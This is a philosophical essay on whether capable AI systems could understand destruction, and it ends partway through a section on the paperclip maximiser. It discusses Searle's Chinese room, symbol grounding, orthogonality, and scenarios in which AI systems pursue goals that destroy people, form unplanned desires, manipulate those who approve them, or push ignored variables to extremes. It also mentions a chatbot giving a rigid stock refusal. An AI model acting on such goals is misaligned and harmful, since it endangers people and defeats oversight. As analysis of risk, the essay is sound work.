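# Can AI Systems Understand Destruction? Intelligence, Understanding and the Risk of Catastrophe

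## What it would take to understand destruction

In most accounts of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), a highly capable system destroys infrastructure, institutions or, at worst, humanity. Whether such a system would understand that it was destroying anything is a separate question, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about it. The answer affects how people should think about loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Most of the systems now under discussion are language models, which are neural networks that developers train first to continue text and then to answer questions and take actions. A language model that can use tools and take a series of actions towards a task is called an agent.

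Suppose a demolition firm fixes explosive charges to the columns of an empty twenty-storey block of flats and sets them off on a Sunday morning. The columns fail, the floors drop onto one another, and a few seconds later there is a heap of concrete and steel. Now suppose instead that a bomber fixes the same charges to the same columns, on a morning when every resident happens to be out. An engineer who had only a seismograph trace of each collapse could not tell them apart. Yet most people would call the bombing destruction in a sense in which the demolition was not. (English does allow "the firm destroyed the tower". The sense at issue here is the narrower one, in which somebody has lost something.)

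The difference lies in facts that the trace does not contain. The bombed block was still in use as housing that morning and eighty households depended on it, whereas the condemned block had stopped serving as housing a year earlier and nobody depended on it. The firm wanted to clear a site for a school, while the bomber wanted to deprive people of their homes. Without the charges, the condemned block would have decayed until somebody else pulled it down, but the occupied one would have housed people for decades. These facts about function, purpose, dependence and loss are the explanatory context in which a physical change counts as destruction.

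An event can be destruction even if nobody intended it, and this will also be true of events that AI systems cause. If a demolition firm misreads an address and blows up the occupied block next door, eighty households lose their homes even though the firm only meant to clear a site. Earthquakes also destroy towns, though they have no purpose.

### The argument and its premises

From examples like this one can build an argument that a very capable AI system might not know destruction when it causes it.

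1. The concept of destruction applies only within explanations of what existed, what it was for and who lost by its end.
2. To have the concept, a system must be able to use such explanations.
3. Instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to a goal across many situations, whatever the goal, does not supply that ability.
4. So a highly capable AI system may lack the concept of destruction.

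No single published text appears to set out the argument in this form, so it is best treated as a reconstruction from claims that different writers have defended. Here, having a concept means having it oneself, not just producing the word for it correctly. Understanding something means grasping what it is and why it is so, well enough to explain it, apply it to new cases and say what would have happened if things had been different.

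The way people argue about contested cases is one reason to accept premise 1. A tenant whom the council moved out against her will may insist that the demolition was destruction too. She will argue that the block was sound, that her neighbours relied on one another and that the school could have gone elsewhere, rather than describe the collapse in more detail. Premise 2 is an older idea. *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) quotes the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that people grasp what something means by seeing how it connects with everything around it, including what brings it about, what follows from it and what it is for.

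The closest published work to this conclusion is Cappelen and Dever's (2024) *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, which argues that AI systems could have "alien" contents, meanings that match none of ours. Cappelen and Dever imagine a data-mining system asked to find out why lifespans in a community are falling. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system, and the factor that connects them may be one that no human word describes. They also point out that when a system prints "Lucie is high risk", it takes a further, controversial argument to show that the output means that Lucie is high risk. By the same reasoning, a system could print "the tower was destroyed" and mean less than people do, perhaps only that the tower no longer stands. If told to avoid destruction, such a system would refuse the lawful demolition but would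 not object to erasing the only register of who owns the flats. Cappelen and Dever claim only that alien contents are possible, and they call much of their discussion exploratory.

Most of the disagreement will be about premise 3. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) responds to Müller and Cannon, who distinguish instrumental intelligence from general intelligence, the whole collection of human cognitive abilities. For instrumental intelligence, they cite the computer scientists Legg and Hutter, who define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That definition does not mention what things are for or who depends on them, and premise 3 relies on this omission. Müller and Cannon believe that instrumental intelligence excludes some abilities, such as ethical reasoning. Häggström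 replies that he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal, so he treats all intelligence as instrumental.

If he is right, there is some doubt about premise 3. A system that pursues goals among people has to predict what people will do, and people guard, insure and go to court over the things they depend on. The police would keep stopping a planner that could not tell an occupied block from a condemned one. Success across "a wide range of environments" that contain people would therefore seem to require a good deal of explanatory context. A defender of the premise can answer that the planner needs to know only that occupied buildings bring police, not why they do. The physicist David Deutsch draws a similar distinction in science, between extracting theories from data and guessing at explanations, in remarks that appear in The Decoder's *Physicist David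 Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. How well a planner can do by knowing such regularities without their explanations is partly an empirical question.

Language models may also acquire the concept in a way that has little to do with planning. *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* distinguishes context, the world people experience and live in, from "co-text", the numerical relations between pieces of text. Language models compute only co-text, and on this account they do not understand meaning by themselves. But co-text makes up for missing context remarkably well, because its patterns come from human language use. People who write about bombed and demolished buildings often discuss tenants, rents, memorials and planning disputes. A model trained on their writing has processed the explanatory context of destruction many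 thousands of times, though only as text.

The "may" in the conclusion is warranted because premises 1 to 3 establish at most that instrumental intelligence does not guarantee the concept. They leave open whether any actual system lacks it.

### Infants, dogs and a broken vase

A vase falls off a shelf and shatters in front of a baby and a dog. Both startle, but neither knows that the vase was the only thing its owner had kept from her grandmother's house.

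Premise 1 is consistent with the objection that the fall destroyed the vase whether or not anybody in the room could explain it. The breakage counts as destruction because of facts that an explanation would cite, and those facts would hold even in an empty house. Premise 2 concerns what a witness needs in order to see the breakage as destruction.

A harder objection is that the baby and the dog do take in some of what has happened. The baby may notice that the thing on the shelf has gone. The dog may slink away because breakages have gone with shouting before, and if somebody tears up its bed, it may look for the bed that night. They may lack the concept of destruction or have a little of it, and varying the case would help show which. The owner could cheerfully smash an old jar to make a mosaic. If the dog still slinks away, it was responding to the noise and shards and not to anyone's loss.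 *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* points out that scientists have long asked whether animals, infants and patients with brain injuries have concepts, and that their methods can be used to evaluate AI systems.

The vase cases are imaginary and settle nothing about real dogs, but they suggest that the concept of destruction has parts that a creature could have separately. A creature can notice that a thing has changed, or that the change is irreversible, without noticing that the thing no longer does its job. It can miss what it has lost without recognizing what others have lost. It is harder still to work out what people one has never met would have if the destruction had not happened. Premises 1 and 2 seem right for the full concept but too strong for its simpler forms, where some grasp of irreversible change or of one's own loss is present with very little explanation. The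 argument can therefore support only the claim that a highly capable system may have the concept to a low degree.

Even that assumes a single scale, which may not suit machines. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that human understanding generally grows smoothly from beginner to expert, whereas AI systems show what researchers call jagged intelligence. They can solve research-level mathematics problems and still assert that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Unlike a dog or a small child, a system with a jagged grasp of destruction might discuss the bombing of cities as knowledgeably as a historian and then, during a routine task, treat an occupied building as an obstacle. A good answer about bombing would therefore be weak evidence of how the system would treat the building.

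### Kinds of understanding

Specifying what the system is supposed to understand clears up some of the confusion. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every claim about machine understanding should answer a question of the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a particular system and T a particular target. Different targets give different kinds of understanding. A translator can understand the word "demolition" perfectly without knowing anything about a particular tower. A structural engineer understands the tower's physical structure, including which column carries which load. A housing officer may know nothing about the columns but understand better than either of them why the tower's collapse would be a disaster. Placing explosive charges well requires the engineer's understanding but none of the housing officer's, and having the first without the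 second is roughly the danger at issue in the argument.

The choice of S also matters. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained model by itself from the same model with tools or databases, and both from a larger unit that may include a person. A language model with no access to records cannot know whether anyone lives in a given block, but it might if it were connected to the city's housing register. A model and a human supervisor together might understand what is at stake even if the model alone does not, but if the supervisor left, the model would be operating without that understanding.

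Chen and colleagues sort accounts of understanding into two main families. On model-based accounts, understanding lies in what the system has inside, such as a representation that mirrors the structure of the thing understood. On ability-based accounts, it lies in what the system can do. They illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION uses the formula *d* = ½*gt*², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. Someone who thinks test scores constitute understanding will prefer LOOK-UP, while someone who treats them only as evidence will prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time. An ability-based account can also favor EQUATION if the test includes times that are not in the table, since LOOK-UP cannot answer those questions.

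A table of past collapses, each labelled "destruction" or "clearance", would be the equivalent of LOOK-UP for this subject. It might do very well on familiar buildings, but it would fail on the first case that differed in a relevant way, such as a condemned block into which forty homeless families had moved the previous winter. To get that case right, a system has to work out who depends on the building now. The philosopher James Woodward, whom Chen and colleagues cite, ties understanding to the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Such questions distinguish a table from an explanation better than any number of ordinary questions do.

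Leyton-Brown and Shoham go further and define understanding by answers alone, without any look inside the system. A subject is a set of questions, together with a probability for each question and a score between 0 and 1 for each possible answer. A system understands the subject if it meets two conditions:

- its average score reaches a passing grade, for example 0.7;
- the probability that it gives a ridiculous answer, one that scores 0, stays below a very small threshold, for example 0.001.

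For destruction, the second condition matters most. An agent that judged 1,999 buildings sensibly but classed the 2,000th, a working hospital, as rubble would satisfy both conditions, yet nobody would want it in charge of demolition. The tester can partly address this by giving important questions more weight or tightening the threshold, but a tighter threshold means the test needs more questions before anyone can be confident of the result. Leyton-Brown and Shoham show that explanations reduce this number, because a system that explains why the hospital must stand has in effect answered many similar questions. They concluded in 2024 that language models did not understand any nontrivial domain, but that tells us little about current models.

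Chen and colleagues discuss two further requirements, which they treat as optional additions to the main accounts. The first is the right history. A system may understand strawberries only if strawberries, or people who had encountered them, played the right part in producing its representations. The second is experience. When a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is, she means that the girl has not felt it, even if she can use the word correctly. Defays (2026), in *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*, likewise holds that understanding the word "slippery" consists in part in having nearly fallen, and that current AI systems lack this kind of understanding. If loss is like love, a machine that has never lost anything would lack the full concept, however well it answered questions about it. The definition of understanding used here does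 not include experience, mainly because there is no accepted measure of it and because a system without it could still tell the occupied block from the condemned one.

All of this assumes that there is something definite to look for, which the philosopher Martin Stokhof doubts. In *On Travelling Concepts* (2025), he argues that understanding "travels", meaning that people use the same word in classrooms, laboratories and quarrels, and it takes on somewhat different features in each. It also comes in degrees and is relative to a comparison class, so someone can understand calculus well for a high-school pupil but badly for an engineer. As an example of a failure to understand, he gives his watch, which reminds him to stand up every hour. The watch does not know when he is ill and should stay in bed, and it could not work out a better response if he were. Stokhof does not think that a question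 such as "Does this system understand?" has a yes or no answer. He makes the same point about explanation, since explaining why a friend is angry differs from explaining an experimental result, and neither is the real concept of explanation.

Stokhof's view is a problem for premise 1, which relies on the word "explanations" as if its meaning were clear, but the problem is less serious than it looks. Someone deciding whether an agent may plan demolitions needs to know whether it can do what a competent site manager does, which includes stopping the countdown when a light comes on in a window. She can find that out without knowing the essence of understanding. Stokhof's view rules out only the general question about understanding, and the specific questions that remain are enough to make the argument worth having.

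### Three views of the danger

Suppose the conclusion holds and some very capable system lacks the concept of destruction. People have drawn opposite morals from claims of this kind.

The no-intent argument is that a system without understanding cannot mean to destroy us, so the feared scenario of a hostile machine cannot occur. The argument relies on intentionality, the property a thought or sign has when it is about something. To intend our destruction, a system would need a state that is about us and our destruction, and a system that merely shuffles signs has no such state. The best-known source of the idea is the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man in a room using a rule book to answer Chinese messages without knowing any Chinese.

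According to the no-recognition argument, a system without understanding could destroy what matters without recognising that it does so, and is more dangerous for that reason. Iashvili (2024), in *Beyond Competence*, makes this argument using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension". A pocket calculator is extremely competent at arithmetic but comprehends no mathematics. A chess program beats almost everyone but does not understand that chess is a game, or that losing can make a person bitter. Systems like these are hard to align with human values because they do not understand what alignment means. Developers can filter their outputs and reward good answers, but Iashvili regards this as censorship from outside, which a clever user can get around because the system does not know what the rules are for. Such a system could release a plague that ended civilisation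 "and be none the wiser".

Iashvili's main evidence is thin. In 2024 somebody asked Google's Gemini model whether it would be acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner to avoid a nuclear apocalypse, and it replied that misgendering was never acceptable. The model may not have grasped what a nuclear apocalypse is, but its developers may equally have trained it so hard against one kind of offence that it gave the stock reply whatever it grasped. Iashvili's general claim that current models lack moral reasoning also describes the systems of 2024. The logical point, that something can cause destruction without intending or recognising harm, depends on neither the Gemini example nor this claim. The demolition firm did so when it knocked down the flats at the wrong address.

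The two arguments are compatible, since a system might be incapable of intending to destroy us yet quite capable of doing so by accident. They differ on how worried we should be, but the no-intent argument gives reason for relief only to someone who feared malice alone.

Both assume that the system does not understand. On the no-concern argument, a system could understand destruction fully and still not be moved to avoid it. *AI risk, new executive summary* gives the example of an AI whose programmers tell it to filter out spam. The AI may understand perfectly well what they meant, including the unspoken part about not killing everyone who might send spam, but it need not act on that understanding. Häggström gives a more careful version. He asks whether an AI whose sole goal is to win at the board game Go would have access to the thought that killing all humans is bad. It could certainly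 consider the thought, but it might not accept it, since "bad", read in terms of its own goal, means "fewer games won", and killing everyone need not reduce its wins. Häggström admits that moral realists, who hold that some things are bad whatever anyone's goals are, could challenge this reading of "bad".

Stokhof would probably resist such a sharp distinction between understanding and caring, since he places both in one web of abilities, along with responding and deciding. A person who talked fluently about the eighty households but felt no urge to spare them might seem to us to have missed something. But the bomber in the original example chose the block because he knew what it was for, who lived there and what they would lose.

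## Searle's argument that computers cannot want to kill us

The no-intent argument became well known largely through John Searle's 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the *New York Review of Books*. Bostrom had warned that machines far more capable than people might one day take control of the future from humans. Searle replied that "superintelligent computers rising up and killing us, all by themselves" were not a real danger. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the kind of risk Bostrom describes, quotes the passage at length. Searle wrote that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". This is an odd claim about machines that are assumed to be far more capable than people, and it makes sense only alongside an argument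 Searle published in 1980.

### The man in the room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) set out to refute what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He had no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale University that answered questions about short stories. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story does not say whether he ate it, but people know he did not. Schank's program could give the same answer because it held information about what usually happens in restaurants.

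Searle then imagined doing the computer's job himself:

1. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and the characters are just shapes to him.
2. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its shapes to those in the first.
3. They pass in a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which shapes to send back.
4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and some questions. They call the rules a program, and the shapes he sends back answers.
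5. With practice he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

He also answers questions about English stories. From outside, the two sets of answers look equally good, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. When he answers the Chinese questions, he does everything that a computer running the program does. If running the program does not give him any understanding of Chinese, Searle concludes, it does not give a computer any either. A better program would not help, because every program has what Searle calls syntax but no semantics: it consists of rules for handling symbols by their shape, and a person could follow any such rules without knowing what the symbols mean.

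Stokhof's point that understanding comes in degrees would not have troubled Searle, who says that he understands English well, French less well, German still less and Chinese not at all. His argument depends only on the clear cases of understanding and of its absence, and he classes the computer with his adding machine, which understands nothing.

Researchers at Berkeley made an objection that Searle calls the systems reply. They said that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stacks of characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also rejects the suggestion that a subsystem inside the man understands Chinese. He says the man's English-speaking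 part knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the supposed Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that if handling information were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

The computer scientist John McCarthy disagreed with Searle in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man Mr Hyde and the process that the man carries out in his head Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but McCarthy contended that Jekyll does, provided that certain other conditions for understanding hold. This seems to identify the weak step in Searle's argument. Searle infers from the man's ignorance that there is no understanding anywhere in him, which follows only if the man would necessarily notice any understanding that his own activity produced. People cannot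 observe the processes by which they understand English. Still, McCarthy has not shown that Jekyll understands anything. Searle can fairly object that the only evidence for it is the quality of the answers, and whether good answers show understanding is the question in dispute.

The robot reply, from Yale, holds that a computer will have real understanding if it is put inside a robot with arms, legs and a camera for eyes. Searle first observes that this gives up the claim that symbols alone are enough. Then he imagines himself in the robot's head. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's limbs, but he knows neither fact and goes on matching shapes. Anyone who accepted McCarthy's objection will make it again here, since the argument still relies on the man's ignorance.

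### From symbols to motives

By 2014 Searle had added a second argument, which relies on a distinction between what he calls observer-independent and observer-relative facts. Facts about mountains and molecules are observer-independent because these things exist regardless of what anyone thinks, whereas facts about money and marriage are observer-relative because they depend on people's attitudes. Ned O'Gorman reports these examples in The Hedgehog Review (2014).

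Searle argues that a computer's computation, like money, exists only relative to observers. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) reproduces the passage, in which he says that when he adds 2 and 2 in his head, he is computing regardless of what any observer thinks. When his pocket calculator does the sum, the only observer-independent facts are changes in its electrical state, which amount to a sum only because people read them that way. This goes further than his Chinese room argument, which allowed that a computer handles symbols. As Preston reconstructs the reasoning in a critical paper, computation consists in assigning 0s and 1s, and because physics contains only voltages, that assignment is always relative to an agent who makes it.

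The step to motives then goes roughly like this.

1. In itself a running computer is a series of electrical changes, which people interpret as computation.
2. Beliefs, desires and motives do not depend on interpretation in this way. A woman who wants revenge wants it whether or not anybody thinks so, and only a conscious being can want anything.
3. Running a program does not make a machine conscious.
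4. So a computer has no motives, and therefore no malicious ones.
5. So superintelligent computers that kill us by themselves are not a real danger.

Critics have attacked every step. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle had reviewed alongside Bostrom's, objected in a letter to *The New York Review of Books* to sorting everything into two categories. Whether something is food, he wrote, depends both on the stuff and on the animal that eats it, yet sand is never food, whatever anyone's attitude. In a reply printed with the letter, Searle said that information exists either in conscious thought or in a derivative form in books, computers and temperature gauges, so it depends on consciousness in both cases. Floridi's example still seems to damage step 1. It is a fact about a chess computer's circuits that they are suited to being interpreted as playing chess in a way that a brick's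 molecules are not.

Step 3 is narrower than it may look, because Searle accepted that machines can think. He wrote in 1980 that people are such machines, and that whether some other material could do what brains do is an open empirical question, like whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. In the review he compares an artificial heart, which pumps blood, with a computer model of a heart, which does not. An artificial brain would have to duplicate what brains do, not just model it. As New Savanna notes, nobody knows how much of the brain's biochemistry this would require, and it might require none.

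If consciousness emerges once information processing becomes complex enough, as some people think, then step 3 is false. The political theorist Peter Levine, who is sympathetic to Searle, doubts that it emerges this way. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, he asks why a mouse can feel fear but his laptop cannot, if consciousness is a by-product of advanced processing. The question is reasonable, but it assumes that we would know if the laptop could feel fear.

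Searle's distinction also fits the block of flats fairly well. The failure of the columns is observer-independent, but the flats were somebody's property, and the block somebody's home, only because people treated them that way. Much of the explanatory context that turns a collapse into destruction is therefore observer-relative. If Searle is right, a computer is not one of the observers who give a building its purpose. But something can wreck what people value without valuing anything itself, as an earthquake does, so much depends on whether step 5 follows from step 4.

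### The octopus and the bear

The Chinese room also raises a separate question about what the man inside lacks. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compares the man's position to that of someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains unknown characters using other unknown characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Code-breakers do manage something similar with dead languages, but they already have a first language and experience of the world. A pure symbol system would have to learn Chinese from the dictionary as its *first* language. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could have meaning for the system itself and not only for the people who read its output.

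Harnad's proposed solution works from the bottom up. To tell two horses apart, a system needs what he calls iconic representations, internal copies of the shapes that horses project onto its sensors. To recognise a horse as a horse, it needs categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and stones. The name "horse" attaches to this second kind of representation, and the system can then build further symbols from grounded ones through descriptions of the form "an X is a Y that is Z". Searle imagined a robot whose camera feeds a self-contained symbol-shuffler, but Harnad's scheme has no such separate module, because the sensory representations govern what happens to the symbols.

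Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the problem to language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things outside language that speakers use expressions to convey. They write this relation as a set *M* ⊆ *E* × *I* of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent it can convey. They treat understanding as recovering *i* from *e*. A model trained only to predict text is given many expressions but no intents, so they argue that it cannot learn the relation, however much text it gets.

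Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages over an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it grows lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to, without knowing what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. But when a bear attacks A, and she grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus cannot help. Bender and Koller say it would fail to pass as B at this point, except that the bear eats A before she notices the deception.

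The bear matters because A can no longer make the octopus's vague replies useful by reading a sensible meaning into them, as she does in small talk and even with the catapult. Advice about a weapon has to work with these particular sticks against this particular bear, however generously A interprets it. The octopus has also never seen B deal with such a situation, so it has no earlier reply to copy.

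In one respect, the story no longer works as a forecast about machines. In 2019 Bender and Koller tried a similar plea for help on GPT-2, an early language model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot will give a frightened hiker usable advice. That does not refute Bender and Koller, because plenty of advice about bears is in print and a model could reproduce it without connecting the word "stick" to any actual stick. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, calls the scenarios "illustrative, not diagnostic", which seems right. The scenarios explain what Bender and Koller think is missing from text, but a good or bad reply about a bear does not settle whether a given system has it.

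Changes in training matter more, because developers now train many models on images paired with text, and train agents by letting them act, for instance by running code and seeing whether it works. Bender and Koller restrict their argument to training on form alone, and allow that a model could conceivably learn meaning from other data to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. One of their examples is a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but never shown any program's inputs and outputs, so it cannot learn what running a program does. An agent that runs its own code gets the information this model lacked. If A could send a photograph of the clearing, a model that takes images could at least pick out the sticks.

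None of this would persuade Searle. A photograph reaches the model as numbers, and the man in the robot's head could follow rules to process those numbers without knowing that they show a bear. Bender and Koller object to the limits of the training data, which developers can add to, but Searle's objection applies to any program, whatever its training data.

Pictures also don't help much with destruction, because the bombed tower and the demolished one would look alike in a photograph. Images can ground the word "rubble" and perhaps "building", but whether the place was anybody's home depends on leases, registers and the habits of eighty households, most of which people record in words. A system may therefore learn more about destruction from text than from images.

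### If meaning is use

Searle, like Bender and Koller, assumes that understanding words involves something beyond using them, which a machine could lack. An old reply, usually credited to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, is that the meaning of a word is its use. On this view, knowing what "hamburger" means is being able to order one, send back a burnt one and correct somebody who calls a sandwich a hamburger. The man in the room does almost none of this, which would explain why he seems not to understand. An agent that books tables, reads menus and handles complaints does more of it.

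Bender and Koller accept the slogan that meaning is use but deny that it helps language models. They take "use" to mean what people do with words in the real world to communicate with one another, and say the distribution of words in text is only a trace of that. This is a good answer for a model that has only read text, but a weaker one for an agent that sends messages people act on and has to adjust when they misunderstand it.

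Searle would call this the robot reply again and say that correct use is possible without any understanding. The disagreement is then about whether understanding involves any fact beyond correct use, and no observation of behaviour could settle it. Someone choosing an agent to plan demolitions can leave that question open, as they can with Stokhof's doubts about understanding in general.

If meaning is use, Searle's argument that computers cannot want to kill us fails at the outset. If using "destroy" as people do is enough to understand it, then using it as people do in making and carrying out plans is presumably enough to intend to destroy something.

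### Damage without malice

Even if Searle is right about everything up to step 4, and computers have no motives, step 5 does not follow. Several readers pointed this out immediately.

Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, thinks that Searle is wrong to put a machine's inner processes ahead of its behaviour. Searle had written in the review that the inner processes of an artificial brain are what matter, and that if they are wrong, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". That may be sound advice for somebody who wants to build a mind, but the machine's behaviour matters to anyone it could harm. Hibbard points to Google's efforts to make its self-driving cars safe, though nobody thought the cars wanted to hurt pedestrians. He also lists dangers that don't depend on malice. A computer might delude itself about what it observes, or might modify whatever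 gives it approval, including people. People competing with one another might also use such machines carelessly.

MIRI quotes a footnote in *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom declines to assume that a superintelligent machine would have "true intentionality". He thinks it could, but considers the matter irrelevant to the book's concerns. MIRI also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says the worry is not "spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. His reason is mathematical. If a system chooses values for *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the others to extreme values when doing so improves the ones that count. For example, a planner told to clear a site quickly and cheaply has an objective that depends only on time and cost, so it will ignore the number of households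 left homeless if that saves a day.

MIRI describes a case in which something like this has already happened on a small scale. In 2012, defective code in Knight Capital's trading algorithms made millions of automated trading decisions in forty-five minutes and lost the firm $440 million. The loss is a good test of Searle's distinction because money is his own example of something that exists only through human attitudes. The code lost the firm's money without having any attitudes to money or anything else.

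Searle could reply that a trading program is a tool, and that he never denied that tools do damage. He grants that a conscious person could program robots to kill every human in sight, but he denies that computers would set out to do it "all by themselves". Häggström responds to this claim in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* He accepts the Chinese room for the sake of argument and calls whatever goes on in a computer z-belief and z-desire, with the "z" standing for "zombie". A chess program has a z-desire to win. As it plays large numbers of games against itself, it adjusts the values it gives to different positions, and it may develop a marked tendency to double its rooks on the c-file when the pawns stand in a certain way, even though no programmer told it to. It has then formed a new z-desire by itself, which has the same effect on the game as a real desire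 would. Häggström sees no reason why a far more capable machine could not form a z-desire to get rid of people in the same way, if they stood between it and its goal, as they do in Bostrom's story of a machine built to make paperclips.

This shows that "by itself" and "without real motives" are compatible, which is enough for the objection, though it does not show that such a machine is likely. It also shows what is wrong with Levine's comparison, in the same piece, of computers with tables and chairs, which he thinks are about as likely to rise up against us. Chess programs, unlike tables, search for ways round an opponent, whether or not either is conscious.

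### Stockfish and the dictionary

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI ask whether Stockfish, a leading chess program, "wants" to win, and dismiss the question in a sentence: "That's between you and your dictionary." The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu, who quotes the line in The Hinternet, thinks they dismiss it too quickly. He argues that whether an AI system really wants anything "matters predictively", and that much of their case makes sense only if the machines do become conscious. He also thinks people who worry about AI have retreated from predicting that machines will develop malign intentions to insisting that it makes no difference whether they do.

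The charge of retreat is hard to reconcile with the dates. Bostrom's footnote and Hibbard's comment are from 2014, and MIRI wrote in 2015 that talk of an AI's "goals" and "beliefs" was a convenience the argument didn't need. The claim about prediction is more interesting. We can predict much of what Stockfish does by saying that it wants to win. It will guard its king, take an undefended queen and find a defence that nobody expected. But a person who badly wants to win may also distract her opponent, bribe the arbiter or sulk after losing, and nobody expects any of that from Stockfish. So the kind of wanting a system has matters, and anyone who infers from "it plays to win" that "it will resist being switched off" needs to explain why.

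Whether consciousness makes the difference is less clear. Stockfish does not bribe arbiters because it searches only over moves on a board. A program that could also send messages and spend money might find the bribe. To predict whether it would, one would need to know which actions it can consider and how it scores them. Similarly, MIRI points out that people can predict a bear's behaviour without settling whether it is conscious. Consciousness would matter for prediction if a machine needed it to plan or model other minds as well as people do, which MIRI admits nobody can rule out. In that case, Searle's view would be good news, because unconscious machines would stay less capable than Bostrom fears. But Searle does not argue this. He accepts that unconscious computers can fly aircraft, drive cars and win at chess, and he never says what the limits of their abilities would be.

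The no-intent argument therefore supports only a conditional claim about malice. If only conscious beings can have motives, and if running a program never produces consciousness, then no computer will hate us or destroy us out of spite, at least until somebody builds a machine with the relevant powers of a brain. That would matter for blame, because people judge a bomber differently from a firm that destroys the wrong building after misreading an address. On this view, a computer could not be guilty even if it did what the bomber did, so responsibility would fall on whoever built or used it. But the argument gives the building's residents no reason to think they are safe, since a computer could destroy their building without malice.

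## The paperclip maximiser: understanding human values without caring about them

The best-known story of destruction without malice is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. Someone gives a highly capable AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips. Aaronson, in *Book Review*, quotes Yudkowsky's aphorism that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

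The story depends on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only as a step towards something else. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, suggest picturing a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where an agent can be at any point. Chess computers, for example, range from weak to superhuman, but all have the goal of winning. Müller and Cannon take "more or less" to exclude only paradoxical cases, such as the goal of becoming less intelligent.

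The thesis is about what is possible. It does not imply that intelligent machines will probably have bad goals, or that they will misunderstand good ones. In fact a paperclip maximiser would need to understand people rather well, because they would try to stop it and it would have to predict what they would defend, and how. This suggests a way to set out the no-concern argument:

1. A system that pursues almost any ambitious goal among people does better if it understands what they value and what they would count as destruction.
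2. So a highly capable system will tend to acquire that understanding, whatever its goal.
3. Acquiring the understanding does not by itself change the goal.
4. So such a system could understand destruction fully and cause it anyway.

Step 3 is the contentious one.

### The machine that forces happiness on people

Many people first think the paperclip story makes no sense, because a machine clever enough to defeat humanity would surely understand that nobody meant it to do so to make paperclips. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore has developed this objection at length.

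Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, starts from the psychologist Gary Marcus's example of a computer that has the goal of maximising human pleasure and puts everybody on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to rewards. In a similar example from MIRI, a machine rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. The dopamine machine, which Loosemore calls the nanny, acts in the name of benevolence while the people in its care beg it to stop. Loosemore thinks it is inconsistent to describe the nanny as intelligent enough to be unstoppable and yet as believing that benevolence might involve forcing people into something violently against their will. We would question the sanity of a person who proposed the jars, so he finds it odd to call a machine that proposes them superintelligent.

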